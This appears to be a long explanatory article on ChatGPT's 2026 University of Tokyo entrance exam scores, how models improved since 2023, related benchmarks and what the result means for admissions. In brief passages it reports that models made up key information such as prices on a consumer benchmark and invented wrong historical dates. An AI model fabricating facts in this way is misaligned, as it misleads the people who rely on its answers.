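A single answer could decide the humanities comparison. If, for example, Kawaijuku gave an essay 19 marks out of 20 and a stricter grader gave it zero for exceeding the length limit, ChatGPT's total would fall from 452 to 433, one mark below the top admitted score. The essay would have to be in a subject where ChatGPT did well. It scored only about 15 marks in world history, so even a zero on that whole paper would have left it about 3 marks ahead.

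That is an extreme case, and many small deductions would be more likely to erase the lead. ChatGPT earned about 157 of 240 marks, or 65%, in Japanese and its two optional subjects. If graders had given it 58% in those subjects, it would have had no lead.

In science, ChatGPT would still be about 10 marks ahead if a grader rejected two 20-mark answers outright, and it would take a third rejection to reverse the result. It probably earned between 50 and 60 of the 80 marks in Japanese, so even a zero on that whole paper would have brought it only roughly level with the best applicant.

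Errors could also have affected the human scores. In *大学入学者選抜改革推進委託事業*, Japan's education ministry (2026) acknowledges that mistakes still occur in setting and grading university entrance exams. An error of one or two marks in the top applicant's total would hardly change any of these comparisons.

Luck matters more, because the top admitted score is the highest of about 1,700 successful totals in science and 1,200 in humanities, and whoever comes first out of so many people is usually lucky as well as very able. The same person would probably score somewhat lower on a second exam of equal difficulty. ChatGPT's total may include good luck too, particularly if LifePrompt ran the model more than once, but it wasn't selected as the highest of more than a thousand scores.

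### Where did the 50 marks come from?

None of the accounts breaks down the science total, so the split given earlier, 106.59 marks from the Common Test and 397 from the second stage, is an estimate.

The lead over human applicants is firmer than it first appears. If the graders gave half marks, the decimals in ChatGPT's total score would also fit a Common Test mark of 919 instead of 969, with 402.5 at the second stage. But a mark of 919 is 91.9%, too far below the 97% that IntelliNews and others reported in January. A small doubt remains because the January figure covers 15 subjects, more than Tokyo counts.

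The same method works for the top applicant, using the more exact but unofficial score of 453.60. Given whole-number marks at the second stage, a total ending in .60 means the Common Test mark must end in 60, and 960 is the most plausible for someone who came first.

| | Common Test, out of 110 | Second stage, out of 440 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 106.59 | 397 | 503.59 |
| Top applicant | 105.60 | 348 | 453.60 |
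| Difference | 0.99 | 49 | 49.99 |

On these figures, almost all of the lead came from the second stage. The top applicant could instead have scored 860 on the Common Test, making the second-stage gap 38 marks, or 910 if the university gives half marks, making it 43.5. Either gap would still be most of the lead.

ChatGPT lost about 43 marks at the second stage, while the best applicant lost about 92. There is no way to tell how many of the applicant's lost marks were in mathematics, where ChatGPT lost none.

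### Would ChatGPT have led in earlier years?

ChatGPT's 2026 scores would also have beaten the top admitted scores from 2024 and 2025, though by less. The University of Tokyo lists those scores in the same table as the 2026 ones. The highest humanities total came from Humanities I in both earlier years and from Humanities III in 2026.

| Year | Top score, Science III | ChatGPT's 503.59 would lead by | Top score, humanities | ChatGPT's 452 would lead by |
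| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 464.19 | 39 | 441.62 | 10 |
| 2025 | 473.06 | 31 | 438.54 | 13 |
| 2026 | 453.60 | 50 | 434 | 18 |

These comparisons are rough because the exam papers change each year and the Common Test grew from 900 marks in 2024 to 1,000 in 2025, although the university converts both totals to 110.

In both tracks, the top applicant's score was lower in 2026 than in the other two years. In science, a likely reason is the harder mathematics paper, which would have lowered the best applicants' scores but not ChatGPT's, since it got full marks in mathematics. In an ordinary year, ChatGPT's lead may therefore be closer to 30 to 40 marks than 50, unless it would also have scored higher in the other subjects.

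In humanities, a 10-mark lead over the 2024 applicant would be very fragile, because a 4% cut in the marks outside mathematics and the Common Test would erase it.

### Was it an equal contest?

ChatGPT and the human applicants took the exams under very different conditions. Applicants to the University of Tokyo sit timed papers over two days, writing by hand and from memory, and can't return to an unfinished problem the next day.

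ChatGPT did not face the time pressure that human applicants do. The models in Toshin's test used less than 20 of the 150 minutes that candidates get for mathematics, and at most 4 of the 150 for two history papers. A person writing one character a second needs ten minutes just to write out a 600-character essay. A model also doesn't get tired or nervous, so a bad first paper doesn't affect its second.

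Some conditions favoured the human applicants, who could draw a graph, count the squares on the answer sheet and read the questions without the risk of software misreading a character. But ChatGPT probably lost far fewer marks to these disadvantages than the applicants lost to time pressure.

Satoshi Kurihara, a Keio University professor who heads the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, told Kyodo News that humans and AI should not compete on the same playing field. He argued that AI excels at absorbing huge amounts of existing data, so high scores are as natural for it as fast arithmetic is for a calculator. He added that humans are still better at creating new value.

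Kurihara is right that the contest was unequal, but his explanation doesn't fit the marks very well. If absorbing data were the main advantage, ChatGPT should have done best in world history, where the facts are in many books, and worse on new mathematics problems written after its training data ended. Instead, it got a quarter of the marks in world history and full marks on the mathematics problems. Also, a calculator follows a fixed procedure that someone programmed into it, whereas nobody gave ChatGPT a procedure for problem 6.

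Speed and recall are part of what the exam measures, which is a good reply to the complaint about time and memory. The university could allow six hours for mathematics or let candidates bring textbooks, but it does neither. A student who would have solved problem 6 after another hour gets no credit for it. ChatGPT's answers were better by the exam's own rules, and an employer who wants a quick solution will not care that speed is easy for a model.

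This reply works better for the question of whether ChatGPT would have passed than for whether it is better at mathematics or physics than the best applicant. In a person, speed is a sign of understanding, because someone who immediately sees which method to use has usually practised it a lot and knows why it works. A model's speed depends largely on the computers it runs on, and the same model would give the same answers more slowly on slower machines.

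A fairer test of understanding would give the top applicants as much time as they wanted. By the estimate above, the best science applicant lost about 92 marks at the second stage and would need 49 of them back to match ChatGPT. With a week and access to textbooks, that seems quite possible. The claim that ChatGPT leads under exam conditions is therefore much more secure than any claim that it could solve problems the best applicants could not.

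### Why might an exam predict less about a model than about a person?

In *学習評価*, a set of teaching slides, Lui Yoshida (2026) of the University of Tokyo distinguishes an assessment's reliability, or how stable and consistent its results are, from its validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure. Whether ChatGPT's score would stay the same with stricter graders or repeated runs is a question of reliability. Even if ChatGPT scored 503.59 every time, the exam's validity as a test of AI would still be in doubt.

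An entrance exam samples a small part of what a student can do, and the university uses the result to predict how the student will do over several years of study. This works reasonably well because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who can write six complete proofs in 150 minutes can almost certainly also read a bus timetable, notice that a form is missing a page, and remember what a colleague asked for yesterday, so the exam doesn't need to test these abilities.

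Models learn differently from people, so a model can have one ability without the others that usually accompany it in a human applicant. ChatGPT scored 120 out of 120 in mathematics but about 15 out of 60 in world history, which would be very strange for an applicant to Tokyo. If its scores can differ this much between subjects on the exam, an ability the exam doesn't test could be much weaker still.

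Earlier models with obvious weaknesses also scored well on exams. In *生成AIの性能*, Yoshida (2026) lists two results from 2023: GPT-3.5 reached the pass mark on the US medical licensing exam, and GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the US bar exam. Beside each result, Yoshida warns that the models can still get easy questions wrong and that performance varies with the task. GPT-4 failed the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2024.

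Exams also suit models because each question is short, contains nearly all the information needed, and has an answer the examiner already knows. At work, much of the job may be finding the right file, working out what the client meant, or discovering that the task is impossible as stated. Helping a shopper requires current prices, which a model has to look up. *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), a benchmark of consumer tasks on which GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were among the three best models, found that models tended to make up key information such as prices.

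LifePrompt's head, Endo, predicted that anyone could soon hire a University of Tokyo-level brain cheaply, and advised organisations to think of AI as a remote employee. He is probably right about the price of exam answers. OpenAI charged $14 per million tokens of GPT-5.2's output, and a million tokens is probably more than enough for the working and answers to one set of Tokyo papers. Whether the same model makes a good employee is a separate question, and there is more direct evidence on it than exam scores.

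### How did the same model do on professional tasks?

The best evidence comes from GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI built from the work of experienced professionals. OpenAI presents it as the next step after exam-style questions and, later, applied tasks such as fixing software bugs.

*GDPval* has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. An expert in the occupation writes each task. The model produces the work itself, such as a spreadsheet, a sales presentation or a staff schedule for an urgent care clinic. Other experts compare it with a professional's version, choose the one they prefer and explain why in writing.

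According to OpenAI, judges preferred GPT-5.2 Thinking's work in 49.8% of these comparisons, called it a tie in 21.1% and preferred the professional's in 29.1%. The model therefore won or tied 70.9%, up from 38.8% for GPT-5, released the previous August. OpenAI also estimates that GPT-5.2 worked more than 11 times as fast as the professionals, at under 1% of the cost.

The GDPval result is strong and shows that the model's ability was not confined to exams, but it is less impressive than coming first at Tokyo. In the Tokyo exam, ChatGPT beat the best of about 1,700 successful science applicants. In GDPval, it faced one experienced professional at a time, usually not the best in the country, and lost nearly three times in ten.

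OpenAI describes the tasks as well specified, so someone had already decided exactly what to ask for. A manager who gives vague instructions can expect worse results. OpenAI also recommends human oversight, which makes sense when three in ten pieces of the model's work are worse than a professional's.

### And on everyday tasks?

GPT-5.2 did much worse on *LifeVal*, a benchmark OpenAI published in November 2026 that covers chores outside work, such as arranging childcare, handling money and dealing with official forms. It scored 49.3%, and GPT-6 Astra, released nine months after GPT-5.2, scored 80.6%.

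Park (2026), in *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크*, explains how OpenAI chose the 169 tasks and what the percentages mean. OpenAI started from two large surveys of how people spend their time, then asked 3,995 people how much they would want a personal assistant's help with each activity. Example tasks include completing a Texas food assistance application, looking for a home in a Pennsylvania county and booking tickets for a show in Michigan.

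GPT-5.2's score of 49.3% is an average reward, not the share of tasks it completed. OpenAI runs the model several times on each task, averages the rewards, then averages again across all 169 tasks. It doesn't define the reward exactly, and the reward may include partial credit. If it does, a model could score 50% either by completing half the tasks and failing the rest or by getting halfway through every task. The first model would be far more useful, because people can't get food assistance, for example, with a half-finished application.

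The score is also hard to compare with a person's. OpenAI's chart includes only its own models, and the company has not published the full list of tasks or the grading method. GPT-5.2's 49.3% would be respectable if a capable adult scored 60%, but poor if that adult scored 95%.

*MyPCBench*, a benchmark from outside OpenAI, supports the same conclusion. It tests whether a model can act as a personal assistant on a simulated computer with 17 web applications set up for one fictional user. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.4% on its 184 tasks and was the only one of six models to exceed 50%. Toshin's graders ranked the same model first on the 2026 Tokyo exam, with a best score of nearly 90%. The models mostly failed on long tasks that involved many applications, which the Tokyo exam doesn't include.

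Both gaps could partly reflect how hard each benchmark's designers chose to make the tasks. A score of 90% on one test and 50% on another doesn't prove that the second ability is weaker, since either set of designers could have added easier questions. But most adults can book tickets and fill in forms, and almost none of them could get full marks on Tokyo's science mathematics paper. For these models, the order of difficulty seems to have been close to the reverse.

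OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026, a week after Tokyo's exam ended. It scored 73.0% on LifeVal, nearly 24 points more than GPT-5.2. Later gains were smaller, and GPT-5.6 had reached 80.0% by July. At the highest effort setting, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra both scored about 82.5%, but each attempt at a task cost an estimated $9.65 and $20.04, respectively.

Tokyo's exam could not have shown much of this progress, because GPT-5.2 already had full marks in mathematics and was only 46 marks short of the maximum on the science track as a whole.

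## How did ChatGPT go from failing in 2024 to first place in 2026?

In 2011, researchers at Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) set out to build a program that could pass the University of Tokyo's entrance exam. They gave up in November 2016. LifePrompt began its series of tests in 2023, and over the next three years ChatGPT went from failing to narrowly passing to scoring higher than every admitted applicant.

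### The Todai Robot, 2011 to 2016

The NII project was called the Todai Robot, after the University of Tokyo's Japanese nickname. According to NII Today's *Can a Robot Get Into the University of Tokyo?* (2013), the institute wanted to reunite AI research, which had split into separate fields since the 1980s. It aimed for a high score on the National Center Test, the predecessor of the Common Test, by 2016 and a pass on the University of Tokyo's entrance exam in 2021.

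The "robot" was mainly a collection of programs for different subjects. The mathematics program, for example, translated questions into formal logic that algebra software could solve, while the history programs compared possible answers with textbooks. Researchers also prepared past papers as annotated files that marked details such as underlined words and diagrams. In 2026, LifePrompt gave ChatGPT images of the questions without such annotations.

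In its last mock exam, in 2016, the Todai Robot scored 525 out of 950, or 55%, according to DOGObooks' *Japanese AI Robot To Get A "Real" Job After Failing University Entrance* (2016). Its standard score was 57.1, where the average is 50. That would put it in roughly the top quarter of candidates, but it needed about 80% of the marks to have a chance at the University of Tokyo. It had gained only 14 marks in a year, and the human candidates had improved by more.

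The Japan Times (2016) reported that the team had found a limit to the program's ability to understand exam questions. Noriko Arai, who led the project, said AI was bad at questions that require it to "grasp meaning in a broad spectrum".

Work continued on individual subjects. An AI from NTT, a telecoms company that took part in the project, scored 185 out of 200 on the English written paper of the 2019 Center Test, according to NII's *AI achieved a score of 185 on the English written exam*.

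### LifePrompt's tests, 2023 to 2026

Kyodo News says LifePrompt began testing in 2024, but Endo lists a Common Test run in July 2023. The table gives the results for OpenAI's models. The Common Test has no national pass mark, so the last column shows what each Common Test score would have meant for an applicant to the University of Tokyo.

| Date | Exam | Model | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
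| July 2023 | Common Test | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| January 2024 | Common Test | Probably GPT-4 | 66% | Too low for the second stage in four of six categories |
| March 2024 | Tokyo | GPT-4 | Not reported | Fail |
| January 2025 | Common Test | Probably o1 | 91% | High enough for the second stage in every category |
| March 2025 | Tokyo | o1 | 374 of 550 in science | Pass, including Science III |
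| January 2026 | Common Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 97% | Well above Kawaijuku's estimate for an even chance at Humanities I |
| Spring 2026 | Tokyo | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 503.59 in science, 452 in humanities | Pass, above the top admitted scores |

The three Common Test percentages are for the subjects that applicants to Humanities I usually take. ReseMom (2025), a Japanese education news site, reported a rise of 24.4 percentage points from 2024 to 2025, which is consistent with the rounded figures of 66% and 91%.

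A human applicant with ChatGPT's 2024 score could not have sat the second-stage exam for four of the University of Tokyo's six streams. ChatGPT's 66% on the Common Test was 594 of 900 marks. According to the university, the lowest Common Test marks that qualified applicants for the second stage that year were 623 for Humanities III, 682 for Science II, 691 for Science III and 703 for Science I. Humanities I and II had no such screening that year.

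LifePrompt had GPT-4 take the second-stage exam anyway, and it failed. The press accounts don't give its total, but according to the university, the lowest passing total in 2024 was 314.14 in the science categories and 331.02 in humanities. If GPT-4 failed in every category, as Kyodo News seems to mean, its totals were below those. In that case, ChatGPT gained at least 189 marks in science and 121 in humanities over two years.

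### Did ChatGPT pass in 2025?

In 2025, ChatGPT's o1 model became the first to clear the pass mark in LifePrompt's tests, according to Kyodo News. This conflicts with a well-known quotation from a LifePrompt official, who said in April 2026 that "last year" ChatGPT had not come within range of passing, according to a Yomiuri report carried by Asia News Network.

Figures published at the time support Kyodo's report. In slides dated April 17, 2025, Yutaka Matsuo, an AI professor at the University of Tokyo, cited a Nikkei article of April 6 (Matsuo, 2025). The article reported that o1 had scored 374 and that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model released that January, had scored 369. The lowest passing score for Science III was 368.67, so both models passed. Nikkei, LifePrompt and Kawaijuku ran that test together, as they did in 2026.

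The official was probably thinking of 2024. In the same quotation, the official adds that ChatGPT took "only two years" to reach the top score, which makes sense only if the failure was in 2024. A slip by the official or the translator seems much more likely than a mistake in three separate details of the 2025 result.

Still, the pass for Science III was narrow. With 374, o1 was about 5 marks above the lowest successful applicant and 21 below the average one. R1 was a third of a mark above the minimum passing score, if 369 was its exact total. Neither model's total would have reached the 2024 minimum of 380.48, though that year's papers were different and may have been easier.

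The other science categories were much easier for o1, which scored about 25 marks more than the average successful applicant to Science I and 41 more than the average for Science II. It is therefore safe to say that ChatGPT passed in science in general in 2025, but its place in Science III depended on a few marks from the graders.

### The January 2026 Common Test

GPT-5.2 Thinking averaged 96.9 out of 100 across 15 subjects in January 2026. It got full marks in nine of them, including mathematics, chemistry, informatics, and politics and economics. These were the first perfect subject scores LifePrompt had recorded. The model's lowest score was 90%, in Japanese.

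| | Average over 15 subjects |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.4 |
| Human candidates, estimated | 58.1 |

ChatGPT averaged 96.9, so it lost about 46 of 1,500 marks, all in six subjects. It lost about 10 in Japanese and an average of about 7 in each of the other five. According to Bursa, geography was one of its weaker subjects, partly because of the questions about world maps. Gemini lost about 129 marks, nearly three times as many as ChatGPT.

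The human average is a poor benchmark for Tokyo because applicants to more than 800 institutions take the Common Test. Kawaijuku's estimate for Humanities I is more useful. It expected a score of 89% to give an applicant an even chance of admission in 2026, according to IntelliNews. ChatGPT scored 97%, but the university gives the Common Test so little weight that the 8-point difference adds only about 9 of the 550 marks.

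By 2026, ChatGPT had little room left to improve on the Common Test. Its score rose by 25 percentage points between 2024 and 2025 but by only 6 the next year, even though its lost marks fell by about two thirds, from 9% to 3%. On Tokyo's science track, where it still had many marks to gain, it improved more between 2025 and 2026 than in the year before.

### Where did the extra 130 marks come from?

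ChatGPT's science total rose from 374 in 2025 to 503.59 in 2026. The table breaks down that rise. The Common Test figure for 2025 assumes that o1 also scored about 91% in the science-track subjects, and the last row of marks is the remainder.

| Part of the total | o1, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking, 2026 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common Test, out of 110 | about 100 | about 107 | 7 |
| Mathematics, out of 120 | 38 | 120 | 82 |
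| Japanese, English and two sciences, out of 320 | about 236 | about 277 | 41 |
| **Total, out of 550** | **374** | **503.59** | **130** |

Mathematics accounts for more than 60% of the gain, partly because o1 had been so weak there. It scored 32% in mathematics and about 74% in the other second-stage subjects, so it got into Science III despite its mathematics score.

ChatGPT improved less outside mathematics, but it still closed about half of the gap to a perfect score, losing about 43 second-stage marks in 2026 compared with 84 in 2025. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2's better results in mathematics reflected stronger general reasoning and abstraction. The Tokyo marks give that claim some support, although the improvement didn't extend to world history.

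### What changed in the models?

#### Reasoning before answering

GPT-4 started writing its answer immediately, while the reasoning models o1 and GPT-5.2 Thinking work through a problem before answering. Between the 2024 and 2025 tests, ChatGPT moved from GPT-4 to o1, its Common Test score rose from 66% to 91%, and it passed the University of Tokyo exam for the first time.

DeepSeek R1's result makes it more likely that reasoning was the cause. R1 is also a reasoning model, made by a different company, and it scored within 5 marks of o1. Matsuo describes the two models as about equal. If only o1 had passed, the cause could have been something specific to OpenAI, such as better Japanese training data.

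The comparison would be stronger with an ordinary model from early 2025. Ordinary models had also improved since GPT-4, so some of the 25-point rise might have happened without extra reasoning.

Reasoning by itself can't explain the rise from 2025 to 2026, because o1 already reasoned at length and still got only 38 in mathematics. GPT-5.2 must have made better use of its reasoning, or done more of it.

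#### Training on problems with checkable answers

The most likely reason ChatGPT used its working better is more and better reinforcement learning. The slides from NII include a chart from DeepSeek's report on R1 showing that the average length of the text a model generates grew as training went on. Longer working led to more correct answers, so training reinforced it without anyone having to tell the model to work for longer.

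The slides also describe two ways of getting a better answer by generating many possibilities. One is tree search, in which a program explores different continuations of a text, much as a chess program explores moves. The number of possible texts is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text's length, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ texts of just ten tokens. NII describes the method as limited to tasks such as mathematics and programming.

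The other method is called best-of-N. The model writes several complete answers, and a person or another AI model picks the best one. NII's example happens to be a history question, about which factor contributed most to the fall of the Roman Empire. It gives three possible answers:

- a combination of political corruption and economic decline inside the empire with invasions from outside
- an inefficient and overgrown bureaucracy that could not make quick decisions in a crisis
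- religious change, particularly the spread of Christianity, which weakened traditional Roman values and divided the empire

All three answers are fluent, and a historian could defend each of them. If another model judges them, it may pick the one that merely sounds best.

This may partly explain why ChatGPT did so much better in mathematics than in history in 2026. The accounts give no world history score for o1, so they don't show whether ChatGPT improved in that subject.

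#### Reading images

OpenAI also improved its models' ability to work with images between the two tests. On April 16, 2025, ten days after Nikkei reported that o1 had passed, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini. It said they could reason deeply about visual input and were its first reasoning models able to use and combine all the tools in ChatGPT, including Python and web search.

Better image reading probably helped most in physics and chemistry, which rely heavily on diagrams. The accounts don't give o1's marks in those subjects, so there is no good way to tell how many of the 41 marks this explains. It probably explains little of the rise in mathematics, because a model can read a question perfectly and still leave a gap in a proof.

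#### More computing power and data

A reporter on The Asia Business Daily's talk show said more simply that ChatGPT improved because it had much greater processing power and far more input data. Processing power is a reasonable explanation, since long reasoning and reinforcement learning both need a lot of computing. The data explanation is less convincing, because GPT-4 had already learned from an enormous amount of text, and if more training text were the main cause, the subjects that depend most on reading should have improved the most. The reporter gave no source for either claim.

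### How much could changes of method explain?

LifePrompt didn't run the same experiment three times. The exam, the models and at least some of the conditions changed each year.

In 2025 the Common Test added an information paper, a subject that suits language models. Even if o1 got full marks in it, its overall score of 91% would mean it averaged 90% in the other subjects, so the new paper could have added only about 1 point to the 25-point rise.

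In 2026 the models received the questions as images. DeepSeek R1 accepts only text, so in 2025 someone, or some software, must have converted the questions to text for at least that model. If o1 also received text, it had an easier task than GPT-5.2 did, and comparing their scores understates the improvement.

GPT-5.2 may have had access to Python in 2026, while o1 almost certainly had less access to tools, which would favour the newer model. In OpenAI's own tests, tools raised GPT-5.2's scores by up to 11 percentage points, far less than the rise from 32% to 100% in mathematics.

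Kawaijuku graded the answers in 2025 and 2026, but the accounts don't name a grader for 2024, which makes that year's failure harder to compare with the later results. However, ChatGPT also did much worse in 2024 on the Common Test, where graders don't affect the score.

The difficulty of the exam papers changes every year, but comparing ChatGPT with the top applicant partly corrects for this. ChatGPT finished 99 marks behind the top applicant in 2025 and 50 ahead in 2026, a relative gain of 149 marks, while its own total rose by 130.

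These differences could shift the comparison by perhaps 10 or 20 marks in either direction. That could easily reverse o1's narrow pass for Science III, but the 130-mark improvement would still be large.

### What has happened since?

GPT-5.2, the tested model, was OpenAI's newest when applicants sat the exam in February. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, so GPT-5.2 was no longer "the latest", as Asia News Network called it, when LifePrompt announced the result on April 27. OpenAI has since released several more models, including GPT-6 Astra.

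Other developers' models have since got full marks on harder or newer exams. In July 2026, models from two Chinese companies, Huawei and the social media firm Xiaohongshu, each scored 100% on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, according to Japan Today's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. No AI had done this before, and only a handful of contestants do each year.

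The olympiad is a good next step after Tokyo's mathematics paper because it also requires complete written proofs from school-age candidates. Its problems are much harder, and contestants get four and a half hours for three of them, or 90 minutes per problem, compared with 25 at Tokyo.

South Korea's national exam in November is closer to the Common Test. Claude Opus 5.5 got all 74 English reading and mathematics questions right, in less than five minutes by its own estimate. Jung checked the answers against the official key. Students answer 22 common mathematics questions and 8 from one of three optional areas, while the AI tools answered the questions from all three areas, for a total of 46.

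That exam gives credit only for final answers, so its scores don't measure written arguments. The results suggest that perfect mathematics scores on a national exam have become fairly ordinary for the top paid models. The free version of ChatGPT, which is the only version many of its student users have, did much worse in mathematics.

The Asia Business Daily's talk show reported that some experts expect AI to get full marks in almost every subject on the Tokyo exam within two years. The gap is larger in humanities, where ChatGPT scored 98 marks below the maximum in 2026. By the earlier estimates, it lost about 83 of those marks in Japanese and the two optional subjects. Applicants sit the next Tokyo exam in February 2027.

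## What does the result mean for university admissions?

Neither the University of Tokyo nor Kyoto University appears to have commented publicly on what LifePrompt's result means for its exam. In the press accounts, Kawaijuku's graders discuss ChatGPT's answers but not admissions. Most of the argument about admissions comes from AI researchers, education writers and the head of LifePrompt, and much of it predates the result.

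### Should universities change their written exams?

Satoshi Kurihara, the Keio professor who objected to ranking people against AI, also wants to rethink exams that rely on memory and calculation, according to *Generative AI Performance in Elite Japanese University Entrance Exams*, an unsigned news summary. Hideki Aikawa goes further in *｢高偏差値の価値｣は大暴落* (2026), arguing that AI has caused the value of high exam scores to collapse and that employers and universities no longer prize people for finding the right answer quickly.

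Proposals to rely less on exams long predate ChatGPT. In October 2013, a government council proposed that universities judge applicants on their ability, motivation, aptitude and past activities together, according to the education ministry's *大学入学者選抜改革の最新の動向* (2026).

One could argue for changing the exam because it has become worse at identifying strong applicants, or because the abilities it rewards now matter less, even if it still identifies those applicants. The April result doesn't support the first claim, because the University of Tokyo would have admitted the same people if ChatGPT had failed again.

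The second claim could be true, but a model's score is weak evidence for it. Stronger evidence would be that people with high exam scores now have less of an advantage at university or at work than they did before ChatGPT. LifePrompt's test didn't track any people's outcomes. Kurihara's description also fits the Common Test better than Tokyo's second stage, where applicants write out most of their answers.

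The opposite view is that AI makes supervised exams more useful, because the university knows who wrote the answers and what help that person had. Sagami Women's University applies this reasoning to coursework in its guide for teaching staff, advising them to avoid reports that AI could ghostwrite and suggesting written exams or oral questioning instead. *AI時代の「考える力」をどう育むか* (2026), a magazine feature on high school teaching, includes a school's comment that it is becoming meaningless to have students write something, hand it in and receive a mark. That concern is about unsupervised writing, and supervised exams largely avoid it.

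### Should schools concentrate on the basics?

Satoshi Endo, the head of LifePrompt, took a different view in October 2025, six months before the April result. In his slides for the Tokyo education meeting, he called for schools to take basic education seriously, above all logical thinking and putting thoughts into words.

Endo's reason is that young people will have to direct AI without first spending years on junior work. They will need to explain their thinking to it and avoid accepting whatever it tells them. He connects these abilities to ordinary school subjects, saying that Japanese teaches students to find and express the main points of a long text, and mathematics teaches them to divide a problem into the right parts. He also considers science and social studies important, but puts Japanese and mathematics first.

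By this reasoning, Tokyo's exam already tests much of what students will need. Japanese and mathematics together make up almost half of the second-stage marks on both tracks. But Endo also wants students to notice when something is wrong and try to improve it. An exam barely tests that, because the examiner has already chosen the problem.

Noriko Arai, who led the Todai Robot project, argued in slides for the education ministry that people need advanced reading skills to interpret AI output accurately (*生成AIの教育に及ぼす影響について*, 2024). In her view, hardly anyone can spot its invented facts without strong reading skills, fact-checking skills and expertise in the subject.

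In one of her examples, ChatGPT received zero marks for its answer to a question from Tokyo's 2022 entrance exam. Every century it mentioned was wrong. It said that Babur conquered Turkestan in the 13th century, but he conquered northern India in the 16th.

This example is outdated, since Kawaijuku's graders found in 2026 that ChatGPT had the knowledge but connected it poorly. If anything, that makes Arai's point about reading more important. A student can look up Babur's dates, but has to judge for themselves whether an essay explains why something happened.

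### Are application documents a better test?

The main alternatives to an exam are application documents, school records and interviews, which Japanese universities already use widely. Kamiyama and Kuramoto (2024) report that only 47.9% of university entrants in the 2023 admissions cycle came through general selection, the route that relies mainly on exams. The other routes often require applicants to write about themselves, and the researchers noted growing concern that AI would make these statements a less fair way to select applicants.

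Satoshi Kimura, who works in admissions at Kyushu Institute of Technology, tested how AI affects the review of these documents. (He is not the Kimura who teaches mathematics at Kawaijuku.) His *大学入学者選抜と生成AI* (2025) describes two mock reviews.

| | Learning plans | Short statements of purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | About one B5 page | Normally up to 400 characters |
| Documents | 20 from real applicants, 10 written by AI | 490, written with different amounts of AI help |
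| Who prepared them | Applicants wrote the real ones; admissions staff produced the AI ones | 126 third-year students of information engineering |
| Graders | 4 university staff | 4 students and 1 member of staff |
| Maximum score from each grader | 10 | 6 |

Kimura randomly chose the real learning plans from those submitted by applicants who hadn't declared any AI use, whether or not they had passed. The admissions staff used several chatbots, including ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Graders scored each plan and guessed how much of it AI had written.

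The AI-written plans scored lower, significantly so on two of the five criteria: linking past experience to goals for study, and organising the text so that it answered the question. The graders also guessed which plans were real and which were AI-written, and they were right about 19 of the 20 real plans and 9 of the 10 AI-written ones, an accuracy of 93%.

Even error rates this low would cause trouble in a real admissions round. Suppose that AI wrote 100 of 1,000 plans and graders erred at these rates. They would flag 90 of the AI-written plans and 45 of the 900 honest ones, so a third of the applicants under suspicion would be innocent. Kimura also found that graders tended to give lower marks to documents they suspected, whether or not the writer had used AI. A student with a slightly mechanical style could therefore lose marks without being accused of using AI.

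The short statements were harder to judge. Kimura concluded that graders could not reliably detect AI use from a short text alone, and that detection software was not accurate enough for admissions.

He had the students write statements without AI, with AI alone, and after using AI as a discussion partner. Statements by AI alone generally scored lower. The discussions helped weaker writers most, according to the line Kimura fitted to the scores:

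**Score after discussion with AI = 0.3856 × unaided score + 1.98**

A student who scored 1 out of 6 unaided would be expected to score about 2.4 after using AI, and one who scored 5 about 3.9. The gap between them would shrink from 4 marks to about 1.5.

Much of this would happen without AI, because a student with a very low score has often been unlucky as well as weak and will tend to do better on a second attempt. Kimura's figures allow a rough correction for this. Dividing the slope of the line (0.3856) by the correlation between the two sets of scores (0.482) gives 0.80, which means the scores after discussion with AI were about 80% as spread out as the unaided ones. This supports Kimura's conclusion that AI makes it harder to tell applicants apart, though the effect is smaller than the slope alone suggests.

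The study is small, and the students wrote their statements in May 2023. The models of that time probably wrote much worse statements than GPT-5.2 would. Kimura said his finding about low AI scores applied only to the present, and he thought universities would soon struggle to keep using statements of purpose in the same way. He recommends designing the questions on the assumption that applicants have AI, and changing the criteria and their weights.

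Teachers and cram schools already help applicants write their personal statements. AI makes that help cheap and available to everyone, which may be fairer to applicants who can't pay for a tutor. But a statement written with AI doesn't show the university what the applicant can do alone.

#### What are the rules on AI in applications?

The education ministry lets universities make their own rules on applicants' use of AI. Its August 2025 guidance gives three examples. One university tells applicants to think and write for themselves, but doesn't let the use of AI affect its evaluation. Another doesn't treat AI output as an applicant's own work and bans AI unless the university says otherwise. A third makes applicants responsible for submitting something they have thought through.

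The first rule is easy to apply but does not try to separate the applicant's work from the model's. The second is meant to keep them separate, but Kimura's results suggest that a university could not reliably enforce it for short texts.

A university could also make AI part of the selection. iU (2025), a professional university in Tokyo, announced a "Generative AI-Based" selection method for 2027 admissions. This approach removes the need to catch applicants using AI, but universities would probably have to supply the model. Otherwise, applicants who could pay for better tools might have a large advantage, judging by the gap between paid Claude and free ChatGPT in Jung's Korean test.

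### Can supervised exams keep AI out?

On November 15, 2026, the top scorer in South Korea's national exam for tax accountants confessed to cheating with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Top scorer on South Korean tax exam confesses to cheating with AI* (2026). The man, who gave only his surname, Han, had earned near-perfect marks on hundreds of questions in two exams in April and July. He photographed the questions with a tiny camera, sent the pictures to an AI tool and read the answers on a smartphone.

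LifePrompt's test had already shown that a model can score very well when given images of the questions. Cheating by phone used to require an expert at the other end who was willing to break the rules. Han needed only an AI tool, which made the plan cheaper and left no accomplice who might reveal it.

Cheating with a phone is probably easier on the Common Test than on Tokyo's second-stage exam, because a candidate only has to read the numbers of the right options. Copying a full mathematical proof from a phone takes a long time, and someone who keeps looking down at a screen is easier to notice.

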